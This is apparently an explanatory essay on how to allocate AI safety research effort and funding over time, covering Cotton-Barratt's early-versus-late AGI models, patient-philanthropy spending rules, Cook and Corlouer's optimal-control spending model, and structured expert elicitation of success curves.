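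Preparing for S might mean guessing what kind of AI will arrive and solving the problem only for that kind. In the comments on *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, his announcement of the work, he suggested studying the most plausible designs for AGI, developing ways to contain it, and building good datasets of human values in case machines could learn values easily. He conceded that all of these could prove useless. Preparing for L leaves time for broader theory and for encouraging people into careers that take decades to produce results.

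### The direct model

The direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. For either problem X, which can be S or L:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

- v(X) is the expected value of one extra unit of work on X.
- p(X) is the probability that the world will face X.
- m(X) is the probability that the extra unit solves X.

With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt had defended in 2014, the slope of the success curve is k/x, where x is total work and k is a constant. Now write r(X) for all the relevant work that X will have received by the time people need a solution, and n(X) for the relevance of a unit done today compared with one done just before AGI arrives. Then:

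m(X) = k × n(X) / r(X)

Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L makes k cancel:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours work aimed at early arrival. The probability ratio will usually be below 1, but the other two ratios can outweigh it because people see near problems more clearly and L will attract far more work in total.

Cancelling k assumes that people are about equally ignorant of how hard the two problems are. Cotton-Barratt kept a separate constant for each problem in a fuller version, but dropped them from the simple one because they rarely differ much. Even if the difficulty of one problem could span six orders of magnitude and the other only three, the constants would differ by a factor of 2.

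### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt called the assumption that present work attracts no future work "particularly questionable". His growth model takes the opposite extreme, in which the work already done on each problem drives exponential growth in research until AGI arrives. If h(X) is the total work on problem X so far, an extra unit today raises the total by a fraction 1/h(X), and the total stays larger by that fraction from then on.

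If a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years and someone adds one more, the total rises by 1 percent. If the added year attracts enough further work to keep the total 1 percent higher, the field will have 1,010 researcher-years when it would have had 1,000, and 10,100 when it would have had 10,000. At 13 percentage points per doubling, as in the report's worked example, the extra 1 percent adds about 0.19 points to the chance of success at either date. If the extra researcher-year had attracted nobody, it would have added about 0.019 points at 1,000 researcher-years and 0.0019 at 10,000.

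The arrival date therefore drops out. An extra unit is worth p(X) × k/h(X), which gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The more neglected problem gains more from an extra unit of work, but only its neglect so far matters. The relevance of today's work, n(X), also drops out. That makes sense if the benefit comes from the people the work attracts, who will choose their own problems later.

The model assumes exponential growth until the moment of need, which Cotton-Barratt thought was probably unrealistic. He noted that this assumption favours L. The model also treats the two problems as independent, so research on S never draws people into research on L. He couldn't tell which way this simplification biases the result.

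### The estimates from the Future of Humanity Institute

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate each ratio. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. He collected five estimates of each of the other ratios without a discussion.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of early arrival against late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
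| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work on each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the time AGI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give:

direct model: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

growth model: 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

An extra unit of work aimed at early arrival of AGI is worth about three times as much, in direct effect, as one aimed at late arrival. If the benefit comes through growth, the unit aimed at late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much as the one aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

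By these two results, attracting further work multiplies the value of late-aimed research five times as much as it does for early-aimed research. He concluded that people working on L should choose projects largely for how well they would attract attention and more researchers. He thus kept much of Ord's advice for late arrival, but allowed that early arrival may call for technical research now.

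All the inputs are judgments by a few colleagues at one institute. In the direct model, the lowest estimate of every ratio gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes work on L about eight times as valuable as work on S. The highest estimates give 1.7 × 3 × 30, which makes work on S about 150 times as valuable as work on L. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17.

These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since it's unlikely that one person gave the lowest estimate for every input. A less extreme test keeps the median probability ratio of 0.22 and pairs each estimate of relevance with each estimate of total work. Nineteen of the 25 pairs favour early arrival. If only one input is changed at a time, only the ratio of total work can reverse the direct result. Its lowest estimate, 1.4, reduces that result from 3.3 to 0.46.

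The growth result is easier to reverse. Two of the five estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, are high enough to reverse it on their own, and different timelines can also reverse it. Linear interpolation between the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey gives a probability of roughly 39 percent for arrival before 2035 and a little over 50 percent for arrival in the following fifty years. The ratio is then about 0.7 instead of 0.22, and the growth model favours early arrival by about two to one. The dates from the most-cited researchers give a ratio of about 0.4, which still tips the growth model slightly towards S. This is a crude way to combine many people's forecasts, but it shows that the case for L depended on the institute's own researchers putting much less weight on early arrival than the experts they had surveyed.

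Uncertainty about the ratio of total work also affects the result. The value of a unit depends on 1/r(X), so the correct input is the average of 1/r(X), not the average of r(X). Suppose r(S) is certain and the five estimates in the table are equally likely values of r(L)/r(S). Futures in which late AGI still receives little work then count heavily, because an extra unit would achieve more in them. The effective ratio is 4.6 instead of 10, and the direct result falls to 1.5. If uncertainty about r(S) accounts for the whole spread instead, the result rises to 4.4. Cotton-Barratt flagged this problem but used the median.

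The researchers may also have underestimated how fast the field would grow. If S and L share one growth rate, the median ratios of 10 for total work and 3 for past work imply that research on a problem grows only about 3.3-fold between a typical early arrival date and a typical late one. Over the 35 years between those dates, that is about 3.5 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer later guessed that safety spending had grown 25 percent a year. Growth that fast can't last for decades, but even a few more years of it would raise r(L)/r(S) and strengthen the direct case for early arrival.

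### How much rests on logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt warned that both models relied considerably on the logarithmic assumption, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions. Repeating the derivations with other success curves and the same median estimates shows how much the conclusions change.

| How the chance of success responds to total work | Direct model, v(S)/v(L) | Growth model, v(S)/v(L) |
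|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds the same amount | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Rises with the square root | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Rises with the logarithm | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Chance of failure halves with each doubling | 33 | 6.6 |

Under the square-root law that Wagner-Döbler found in the early phases of some sciences, the direct model rates S and L equally, while the growth model favours L by about five to one. In the last row, the first efforts on a problem achieve most of what is possible, and both models strongly favour early arrival. Someone who accepts all of the institute's medians can therefore reach any of these answers, depending on which curve they choose.

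An S-shaped curve can overturn the direct result. Suppose research will have raised the chance of success to only 1 percent if AGI comes early, but to 50 percent if it comes late. A logistic curve is about 25 times as steep at 50 percent as at 1 percent. After accounting for the probabilities and for nearsightedness, an extra unit of research aimed at late arrival is worth about 75 times as much as one aimed at early arrival. Someone with this view would consider the early scenario nearly hopeless and see little reason to hedge against it with more research.

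Neither model accounts for serial depth, because r(X) is a total and ignores the order of the work. If the work had to be done strictly in sequence, doubling the number of researchers in the last few years might add nothing. The total r(L) would then overstate what late researchers can achieve, and work done today on the first steps towards L would be worth more than the direct model implies.

Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the outputs at face value, but he thought they gave good reason to believe that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good project aimed at one scenario would then often beat an ordinary project aimed at the other. That holds for most of the institute's estimates, though the S-shaped example is nearly an exception. He found only weak support for shifting effort towards early arrival, and suggested separate projects for the two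 scenarios rather than a single strategy for both. He also warned that if the early work grew too large and gave the impression that AGI was sure to arrive soon, people might stop listening when the date passed, just when the more likely late scenario needed their attention.

Ord's decade of capacity building ended in 2024 without AGI. In January 2026, the editor of a forum that had carried his essay asked readers whether people should have put more into community growth and less into research over that period. One commenter was confident that they should have, because the movement still lacked the talent and influence needed to address its problems. A few comments are weak evidence, and the absence of AGI by 2024 doesn't show that hedging against it was a mistake. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 percent range from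 3 to 100 years away. He also argues that direct work is more valuable if done now, while the field is still neglected.

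## How fast a funder should spend, 2020 to 2022

Cotton-Barratt's models compare one unit of work with another. They leave out money, which can earn interest and buy more work later. A foundation with an endowment has to decide what share of it to spend each year. Models of that decision from 2020 to 2022 produced answers ranging from almost nothing to 35 percent.

### The case for patience

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A patient philanthropist values a benefit fifty years from now almost as much as the same benefit today, so they lose little by waiting while their money grows.

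Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, a revision of a 2021 working paper, starts from a standard result about a single spender. The fund earns interest at rate r, the funder discounts future benefits at rate δ, and each extra dollar spent in the same year does less good than the one before. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra dollars falls. The best plan spends a constant share of the fund:

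share to spend each year = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

If γ is 1, the benefit from a year's spending grows with the logarithm of the amount spent. The interest rate then cancels out, and the share to spend each year equals the discount rate. The essayist Michael Dickens uses the same formula in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* and traces it to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work.

With γ at 1, a funder who discounts at 0.5 percent a year spends 0.5 percent of the fund each year. At 5 percent interest, both the fund and the annual spending grow by 4.5 percent a year. A funder who starts with the same amount and discounts at 2 percent spends four times as much at first, and the patient funder's annual spending takes 92 years to catch up. If γ is only 0.5, the formula tells the patient funder to spend a negative share of the fund each year. No best plan exists then, because the funder always does better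 by waiting a little longer to spend.

Other funders can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose a patient and an impatient funder care about the same cause, and their preferences differ only in the discount rate. In the simplest equilibrium of Trammell's game, the impatient funder spends all its money before the patient one spends any. With equal budgets, γ at 1, and discount rates of 0.5 and 3 percent, the patient funder waits 43 years under his formula, or 107 years if it has only a tenth of the combined money.

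Trammell finds that patience can favour waiting even when the goal is to prevent human extinction, which many people regard as the clearest reason to spend early because survival benefits everyone who comes later. If a dollar invested now would buy a larger reduction in risk later, the funder has to choose between protecting the years in between and better protecting everything after them. A more patient funder gives less weight to the years in between.

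All this assumes that good opportunities will still exist after decades of saving, but money set aside for alignment research in 2060 will do nothing for safety if AGI arrives in 2035. A rough correction is to add the yearly chance of AGI to the discount rate. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and the chance is the same each year, this adds about 3.5 percentage points and raises the patient funder's spending from 0.5 to 4 percent a year. The correction is rough because the formula treats the benefit of each year's spending as separate, whereas alignment research accumulates and most of its value depends on the total when AGI arrives.

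### A spending decision every decade

Dickens built a small model to check the intuition that a funder who expects AGI soon should spend faster. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety. Every ten years, for two centuries, the funder chooses what share of the remaining money to spend on research and invests the rest. Dickens chose ten-year steps because yearly decisions would have given his optimiser too many variables to handle.

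The date of AGI follows a log-normal distribution, and so does the difficulty, D, which the model measures as the research spending needed to make AGI safe. If the funder has spent at least D by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder gains a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money left over. If not, everyone dies and the benefit is zero. The funder therefore maximises a sum over decades:

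Σ P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(D is no more than total research spending) × log(money left)

The sooner AGI is expected, the faster a funder should spend. For a median arrival date of 2050, which Dickens took from surveys of researchers, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1 percent a year after that. If it is a decade away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade, falling to 1 or 2 percent if AGI still hasn't arrived.

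That ceiling depends heavily on how much money is worth after AGI. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. He later gave it some value because he worried the draft made the answer trivial, since a funder who can buy only one thing should obviously buy a lot of it.

The logarithm creates a further problem, because its value depends on the unit of money while the value of extinction stays at zero. Suppose extra research would reduce the leftover money from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion. Counted in millions, the logarithm falls from 8.07 to 7.38, so the research is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of survival by at least 1.09. Counted in billions, the logarithm falls from 1.16 to 0.47, so the research would have to multiply that chance by about 2.5. The unit determines how much worse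 the model rates extinction than surviving with little money, and a funder should choose that number deliberately.

A reader asked whether the model could describe people instead of money, with recruitment in place of investment. Dickens tried an example in which the field starts with 1 percent of the labour it needs, recruitment yields 20 percent a year, and the median arrival date is 2050. Under the best plan, everyone builds capacity until 2050, and then about 30 percent of each decade's labour goes into research. This is a more extreme version of Ord's advice, with no early research. Dickens doubted that he had modelled labour correctly, because a researcher, unlike a dollar, is still available after a decade's work.

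### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer gave money no value after AGI and described in more detail how spending becomes safety. Their funder splits each year's spending between research, x_R, and influence, x_I. Influence means some control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal contact with developers or through policy. Three equations describe how the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change:

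dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η_R × R^α_R − λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c(t) − λ_I × I

- r(t) is the growth rate of unspent money. It includes new donations as well as investment returns.
- The exponents η_R and η_I, both below 1, make each extra dollar in a given year buy less than the one before.
- α_R and α_I determine whether existing research or influence makes more of it cheaper (above zero) or more expensive (below zero).
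- λ_R and λ_I are the rates at which old research and old influence lose their value.
- c(t) falls over time as other groups compete for influence over the same developers.

*Preparedness*, S, combines research and influence:

S = (a × R^ρ + (1 − a) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ determines how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. Cook and Corlouer chose a = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3 because they saw alignment as mainly a technical problem that nobody can solve in practice without influencing developers. With those values, 10 units each of research and influence give a preparedness of 10, while 20 units of research and no influence give only 3.6.

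The chance of success, Q, follows the logistic curve from earlier, with preparedness in place of research. The funder chooses spending to maximise the overall probability of success, with a discount rate d for later dates:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × exp(−dt) dt

Finding the best schedule means choosing two spending rates at every moment until 2100. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, makes this manageable by giving each stock a *shadow price*, the amount by which one more unit at that moment would raise U. If v_M, v_R and v_I are the three shadow prices, the best spending at each moment maximises the Hamiltonian:

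H = p × Q × exp(−dt) + v_M × dM/dt + v_R × dR/dt + v_I × dI/dt

The first term is the immediate contribution to U, and the others are the value of changes in the three stocks. Setting the derivative with respect to x_R to zero gives a simple rule when α_R is zero:

v_M = v_R × η_R × x_R^(η_R − 1)

The left side is the value of saving a dollar, and the right side is the value of the research the last dollar buys. The funder should keep spending until the two are equal.

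The shadow price of research is calculated from a sum over arrival dates, like the marginal value of work in the first worked example. The shadow price of money falls at the rate of interest, because a dollar received next year has one year less to grow. Research spending therefore rises while money grows faster than research loses value, and falls after that.

At the final date, the money must be gone and additional research or influence must have no value. These conditions and the starting stocks define a boundary value problem, which Cook and Corlouer solved numerically in a public notebook.

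### Where the inputs came from

The table lists the main inputs, all of them Cook's quick estimates, with his 90 percent intervals.

| Input | Guess | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fund | $4 billion | $1–15 billion | Donors' estimated wealth, and a guess at the share for AI |
| Growth of unspent money, at first | 20% a year | 5–40% | Growth in donors' wealth since 2015 |
| Growth of unspent money, later | 8.5% a year | 3–15% | Past stock market returns |
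| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5–5% | Judgment about other catastrophes |
| Research exponent, η_R | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 | Judgment |
| Influence exponent, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | Judgment |
| Effect of existing research on its cost, α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 | Judgment |
| Loss of research, λ_R | 0.03 a year | 0.01–0.2 | Guess about how soon work on current models goes out of date |
| Loss of influence, λ_I | 0.25 a year | 0.15–3 | Judgment |
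| Lowest influence per dollar, relative to 2015 | 0.02 | 0.001–0.1 | Judgment |

Only the money inputs and the past spending used to set the starting stocks are based on much data. Cook and Corlouer calculated the starting fund by adding the Forbes estimates for two donors, $8.2 billion for Dustin Moskovitz and $17 billion for Sam Bankman-Fried, to $7.1 billion from other sources. They assumed about 15 percent of the total would go to AI risk and rounded down to $4 billion.

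More than half of that wealth belonged to Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks after the model appeared in October 2022. Without his fortune, the same 15 percent comes to about $2.3 billion. Cook and Corlouer had estimated growth of about 20 percent a year, based on a rise from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without Bankman-Fried, the 2022 figure is $15.3 billion and growth is 6 to 7 percent a year. In their test with 5 percent growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were spending. Cook later listed lower funding among the updates he hoped to make.

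With a research exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's budget increases that year's new research by only 23 percent (2^0.3 is 1.23), and spending ten times as much only doubles it. A billion dollars spent evenly over ten years therefore buys about five times as much research as a billion spent in one year, before any loss of relevance. This is a strong reason for a funder not to save everything until the last minute. Cook and Corlouer suggested estimating the exponent from citations or from readers' ratings of alignment research, but they used a guess.

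A 2 percent discount rate makes success in 2100 worth 21 percent as much as success in 2022. The rate mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the funder's work useless. One forecast that Cook and Corlouer considered relevant gives an 18 percent chance of a global catastrophe this century, or only about 0.25 percent a year. The rest of the 2 percent must come from unknown dangers or from the chance that somebody else solves the problem. A lower discount rate would reduce the optimal rate of spending now.

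### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for nine combinations of timelines and difficulty. The easy, medium and hard cases use Cook's three earlier guesses about the success curve. Each cell below shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, followed in brackets by the gain in utility, U, over a plan that spends 2 percent of the fund on research and 2 percent on influence every year.

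| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6–8% (5.85%) | 5–9% (1.55%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and two of the hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures for them in different places. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year, which is below the recommended rate in every case. In most cases, about half the money goes to research and half to influence.

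The gains are relative, so if the 4 percent plan gave a 20 percent chance of success, a gain of 39.3 percent would raise it to about 28 percent. Cook and Corlouer treat the gains as lower bounds, partly because better schedules may exist. When AGI arrives late and alignment is hard, the gain is only 1.55 percent, so the choice of schedule hardly matters.

The high rates also depend on how fast the fund was growing. At 20 percent growth, a funder can spend 12 percent a year and still have more money the next year. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedules were usually only 5 to 15 percent better than a plan that keeps the fund's size constant by spending its growth.

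In November 2022, Cook replaced most of the point estimates with probability distributions and looked for spending plans that did well on average across them. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent after. Cook warned that he had used few random samples, but these rates are probably better guides than the 35 percent in the table, which is optimal only for a funder who is sure that AGI is near, alignment is hard and every other input is right. The rates are close to Dickens's ceiling, although leftover money is worth very different amounts in the two models.

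In Cook and Corlouer's second model, the funder owns a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and money, and can use them up to produce work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. The best plan uses up 5 to 10 percent of this stock a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3 percent if it is 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer present both models as support for faster spending, but the second gives only weak support unless AGI is near. Under its best plan, the funder also uses the stock most heavily after the single most likely arrival date. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. It happens because the stock grows faster than the probability of AGI declines, so a funder who waits loses some chances to help but has more to use in those that remain.

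### What more money would buy

Cook and Corlouer also varied the size of the starting fund and found the best spending schedule for each size. Their results give a returns curve for money. The last two columns, calculated from these results, show the average gain since the row above, in percentage points of utility.

| Starting fund | Utility | Points per extra $1 billion | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
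| $4 million | 0.031 | – | – |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 36 | 0.4 |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 13 | 1.4 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 3.5 | 12 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.8 | 10 |

Although the success curve is S-shaped, the return on each extra dollar falls all the way down the table, mostly because of the research exponent. Each additional unit of preparedness costs more than the last, and this outweighs the increasing returns to preparedness. These numbers don't support a donor's fear that a small contribution is useless until the field reaches some critical size.

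Above $2 billion, each doubling of the fund adds about 10 to 12 percentage points, which is close to the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt derived from ignorance about difficulty. This isn't independent evidence for logarithmic returns, because the agreement results from Cook's guesses about the exponents and the success curve. Below $400 million, a doubling adds very little, and much of the remaining utility comes from research and influence that already exist.

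The table also shows roughly how much losing the FTX money mattered within the model. Halving the fund from $4 billion to $2 billion lowers utility from 0.317 to 0.219, a drop of nearly a third. Slower growth would make the drop larger.

### Why the same curve can favour a sprint or saving

Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late. A funder can spend now and have 10 extra units of preparedness whenever AGI arrives, or save and have 20 extra units only if it arrives late. If each unit added the same amount to the chance of success, the two plans would be equally good.

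On a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.1, whether it is better to save or spend now depends on the initial chance of success. If that chance is 0.1 percent, saving adds 0.32 percentage points and spending now adds 0.17. The curve gets steeper as preparedness grows, so 20 units on one date add more than 10 units on both. If the chance starts at 50 percent, the curve is flattening, so spending now adds 23 points, compared with 19 from saving.

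Earlier timelines can reverse the result for a hard problem. If early arrival has a probability of 80 percent, spending now is better even when the starting chance of success is 0.1 percent, adding 0.17 points compared with 0.13 for saving. The hard row of the table of spending rates shows the same pattern. When the median arrival date is 2030, the hard case requires the fastest spending of all, because savings have little time to grow. When the median is 2040 or 2050, it requires slower spending than the easy case.

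Cook and Corlouer found one set of inputs that favours saving even with a median AGI date of 2030. In it, the chance of success starts at 0.1 percent, the discount rate is 0.5 percent, and research can largely replace influence. The funder in effect bets that AGI will arrive late, when the savings can reach the steep part of the curve. If no affordable amount of spending could reach the steep part this century, a steadier rate is best.

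They also found a case for heavy early spending with a median AGI arrival date of 2050, when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence quickly becomes expensive. If a funder waits, governments and large companies may bid up the price of influence.

The research exponent makes saving unattractive in most other cases. A fund must spend ten times as much in a year to buy twice as much new research that year. At the model's long-run growth rate of 8.5 percent, a fund takes 27 years to grow tenfold.

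Cook and Corlouer also modelled cases where research gets cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, and the best spending rate rose in both. They had expected the rise when existing research makes new work easier to divide among many people. They could not explain it when new work depends increasingly on a few bottlenecks, and left that question for later.

### A warning before AGI

A funder might learn that AGI is close while there is still time to spend. Cook and Corlouer represented this with a "fire alarm", a period before AGI in which the funder knows the arrival date and can spend part of the remaining money on research and influence. They guessed that it would last six months, reasoning that the leading laboratory might hold back a finished AGI because it was unsafe, and a less careful competitor might be half a year behind.

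If the funder gets six months' warning and spends 10 percent of its remaining money in that time, utility is 36 percent higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money spent, it is 56 percent higher. The prospect of a warning also raises the best rate of spending before it arrives, which the researchers had not expected.

Two assumptions help to explain this, because both favour doing more research before the warning. The first is that the research exponent falls to 0.05 during the warning, since panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access would limit what money could do. A tenth of the money would still buy about 89 percent as much new research, so a large reserve adds little. The second is that doubling the research that exists when the warning comes raises output during it by 23 percent.

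The 36 and 56 percent figures are unreliable because of an error that Trammell pointed out. The model uses different exponents before and during the warning, so the relative productivity of the two periods depends on the unit of money. If spending of $100 million a year is counted in millions, the exponent of 0.3 before the warning gives 3.98 units of research and the exponent of 0.05 during it gives 1.26, so the warning period is less productive, as intended. If the same spending is counted in billions, the results are 0.50 and 0.89, so the warning period is more productive.

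Cook replied that counting in millions avoided this reversal, and that the main results assume no spending after a warning. He proposed keeping one exponent throughout and multiplying the output by a constant during the warning, but he never computed the corrected results. He also accepted that if there are many good ways to spend money after a warning, the main results probably recommend spending too fast. The flawed version had the opposite effect, so the model doesn't settle whether a possible warning is a reason to save.

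### What the model leaves out

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI late, was that it leaves out alignment work that would happen whatever the funder did. In the model, research grows only through the funder's spending and the existing stock of research. They suggested adding a term for outside work to the equation for dR/dt. On an S-shaped curve, outside work could make the funder's contribution more valuable by moving the field onto the steep part, or leave little for the funder to add by moving it past that part. The omission matters more now that governments and AI companies also pay for alignment research.

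In the model, spending can't delay AGI. If it could, the best plan would probably shift money from research to influence.

In the model, returns to spending follow the same formula every year. Cook and Corlouer noted that grant-makers had too few staff to assess proposals and too few projects that could absorb large sums. If these shortages ease, extra money will achieve more later, which is a reason to hold some of it back. But early grants can also create organisations that will use later money well. An extended model could make returns depend on how quickly spending had grown, so that a sudden jump from 3 to 30 percent would buy less than a gradual rise.

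Readers worried about such a jump too. One suspected that spending much more would do harm, for example by making the funders seem extravagant, and that funders might already be supporting every project that looked worthwhile. The model excludes both possibilities because, in it, every extra dollar buys at least some research or influence. For anyone who shares these worries, a recommended rate of 30 percent is a reason to look for more good projects before lowering the standard for grants.

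Most of the about 40 parameters that users can set are based on only a few minutes' thought. The solver can also stop at a schedule that is better than similar schedules but not the best overall, though Cook and Corlouer tried to avoid this. Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls all AI safety funding, but that the mistakes he noticed in a quick reading were large enough to make the numerical results unreliable.

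Money may also keep some value after AGI. The funder in Dickens's model wants to have some left at that point, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model does not. Cook later guessed that capital would probably be useless after AGI, because he thought the most likely outcome was human extinction or disempowerment and expected the economy to be very different even if things went well. Someone who shares that view has good reason to spend faster than Dickens's model suggests.

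Most donors control only a small part of the money. Trammell argued that the right choice for such a donor depends on what other funders do and how they respond. Cook said the project had begun with funding to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a field with essentially one large funder. He thought that treating AI safety funders as one was still reasonable because they share a goal. If so, the recommended rate applies to their combined money, and a small donor should not simply copy it. For example, if the best combined rate is 8 percent, a donor with 1 percent of the money should spend all of it now if everyone else is spending 3 percent, but save it if they are spending 15 percent.

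## Eliciting the curve from experts and checking it

Cook drew his success curves alone, in minutes. When nobody can measure a quantity, engineers and risk analysts use *elicitation*, a slower, structured procedure for turning an expert's beliefs into probabilities. It can show whether one person's beliefs are consistent and which belief two people would have to change to agree on the next grant, but it can't supply knowledge that the expert lacks.

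### Levels of research or quantiles of difficulty

An interviewer can name amounts of research, such as 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, and ask for the chance of success at each. Alternatively, the interviewer can name chances of success, such as 10, 50 and 90 percent, and ask how much research each would require. Those amounts are quantiles of the difficulty, D. Since Q(R) is the probability that D is no more than R, both sets of questions describe the same curve, and an interviewer who asks both can catch contradictory answers.

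Quantiles don't work for an expert who thinks that no amount of research is sure to be enough. Someone who believes that alignment has a 30 percent chance of being insoluble can't name the amount of research that would make success 90 percent likely. The interviewer should therefore first ask for the ceiling, which is the probability of success with unlimited research. The interviewer should also ask for the floor, which is the probability of success with no alignment research, because some people think AGI has a fair chance of being safe without any.

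Each amount also needs an arrival date, because 10,000 researcher-years completed by 2030 are not equivalent to 10,000 completed by 2045. A later date leaves more time for steps that must be done in sequence, but more of the early work will have gone out of date. The expert can also infer something about the technology from the date, since AGI in 2030 would probably resemble today's systems more closely than AGI in 2045 would. Five amounts and three dates require fifteen probabilities, more than most people will estimate carefully. A reasonable compromise is to get the full curve for one date and two points for each of the others.

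### A procedure

The interviewer starts by defining success precisely enough that a stranger could judge whether it had happened, because small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

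Experts should estimate the effect of alignment research by imagining that somebody added the research and changed nothing else, because a funder wants to know only what the research itself achieves. If experts are told simply that the world has done 100,000 researcher-years of alignment work by the time AGI arrives, this also suggests to them that governments took the danger seriously and probably did other useful things, which could raise their estimates.

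The interviewer also has to define a researcher-year, because an average researcher in 2021 and a strong one in 2026 with a team of AI assistants may differ several-fold in output. The total should include research that would happen whatever the funder did. The expert also needs to know whether developers will use the results, since a correct method doesn't help if nobody adopts it.

The expert then gives probabilities, with reasons. The interviewer should begin with the extremes, such as an amount of research that would almost certainly be too little, because people who start with a middle value tend to stay too close to it. They should also ask directly about the change that matters to the funder: "If the field had 2,000 researcher-years behind it instead of 1,000, how much would the chance rise?" Otherwise, an expert who rounds every answer to the nearest 5 percent may give the same figure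 for both amounts while believing that the chances differ.

After fitting a curve to the answers, the interviewer shows the expert what it implies and invites corrections.

The last step is to combine the experts' curves, and averaging their parameters can cause a large error. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both use logistic curves. The optimist's has a midpoint of 4,000 researcher-years and a steepness of 0.001, and the pessimist's has a midpoint of 40,000 and a steepness of 0.0001. If the field now stands at 4,000, one more researcher-year raises the probability of success by 25 in 100,000 on the optimist's curve and by about 0.25 in 100,000 on the pessimist's. A funder who trusts them equally should average the probabilities, which gives a gain of about 13 in 100,000. Averaging the midpoints and steepnesses instead produces a curve that is almost flat at 4,000, with a gain of only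 0.003 in 100,000, far below even the pessimist's estimate.

Nearly all of the 13 comes from the optimist's curve, so the funder should keep the separate curves as well as the average. The value of the grant depends mostly on how likely the optimist is to be right.

### Two answers, three curves

Suppose an expert gives a 10 percent chance of success at 1,000 researcher-years and a 50 percent chance at 10,000. (These answers are invented.) *Model fitting* means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces given data or judgments, and three familiar models can reproduce these two answers exactly:

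log-uniform: Q = 0.5 + 0.174 × ln(R/10,000)

logistic in log R: Q = 1 / (1 + (10,000/R)^0.954)

logistic in R: Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.000244 × (R − 10,000)))

The log-uniform curve follows Cotton-Barratt in spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of difficulty, here between about 560 and 178,000 researcher-years. The logistic in R has the shape that Cook and Corlouer used. The logistic in log R gives difficulty a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale.

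| Curve | Chance at 2,000 | Chance at 20,000 | Research needed for a 90% chance | Added by one more researcher-year at 1,000, in chances per 100,000 | The same at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 22% | 62% | 100,000 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Logistic in log R | 18% | 66% | 100,000 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Logistic in R | 12% | 92% | 19,000 | 2 | 6.1 |

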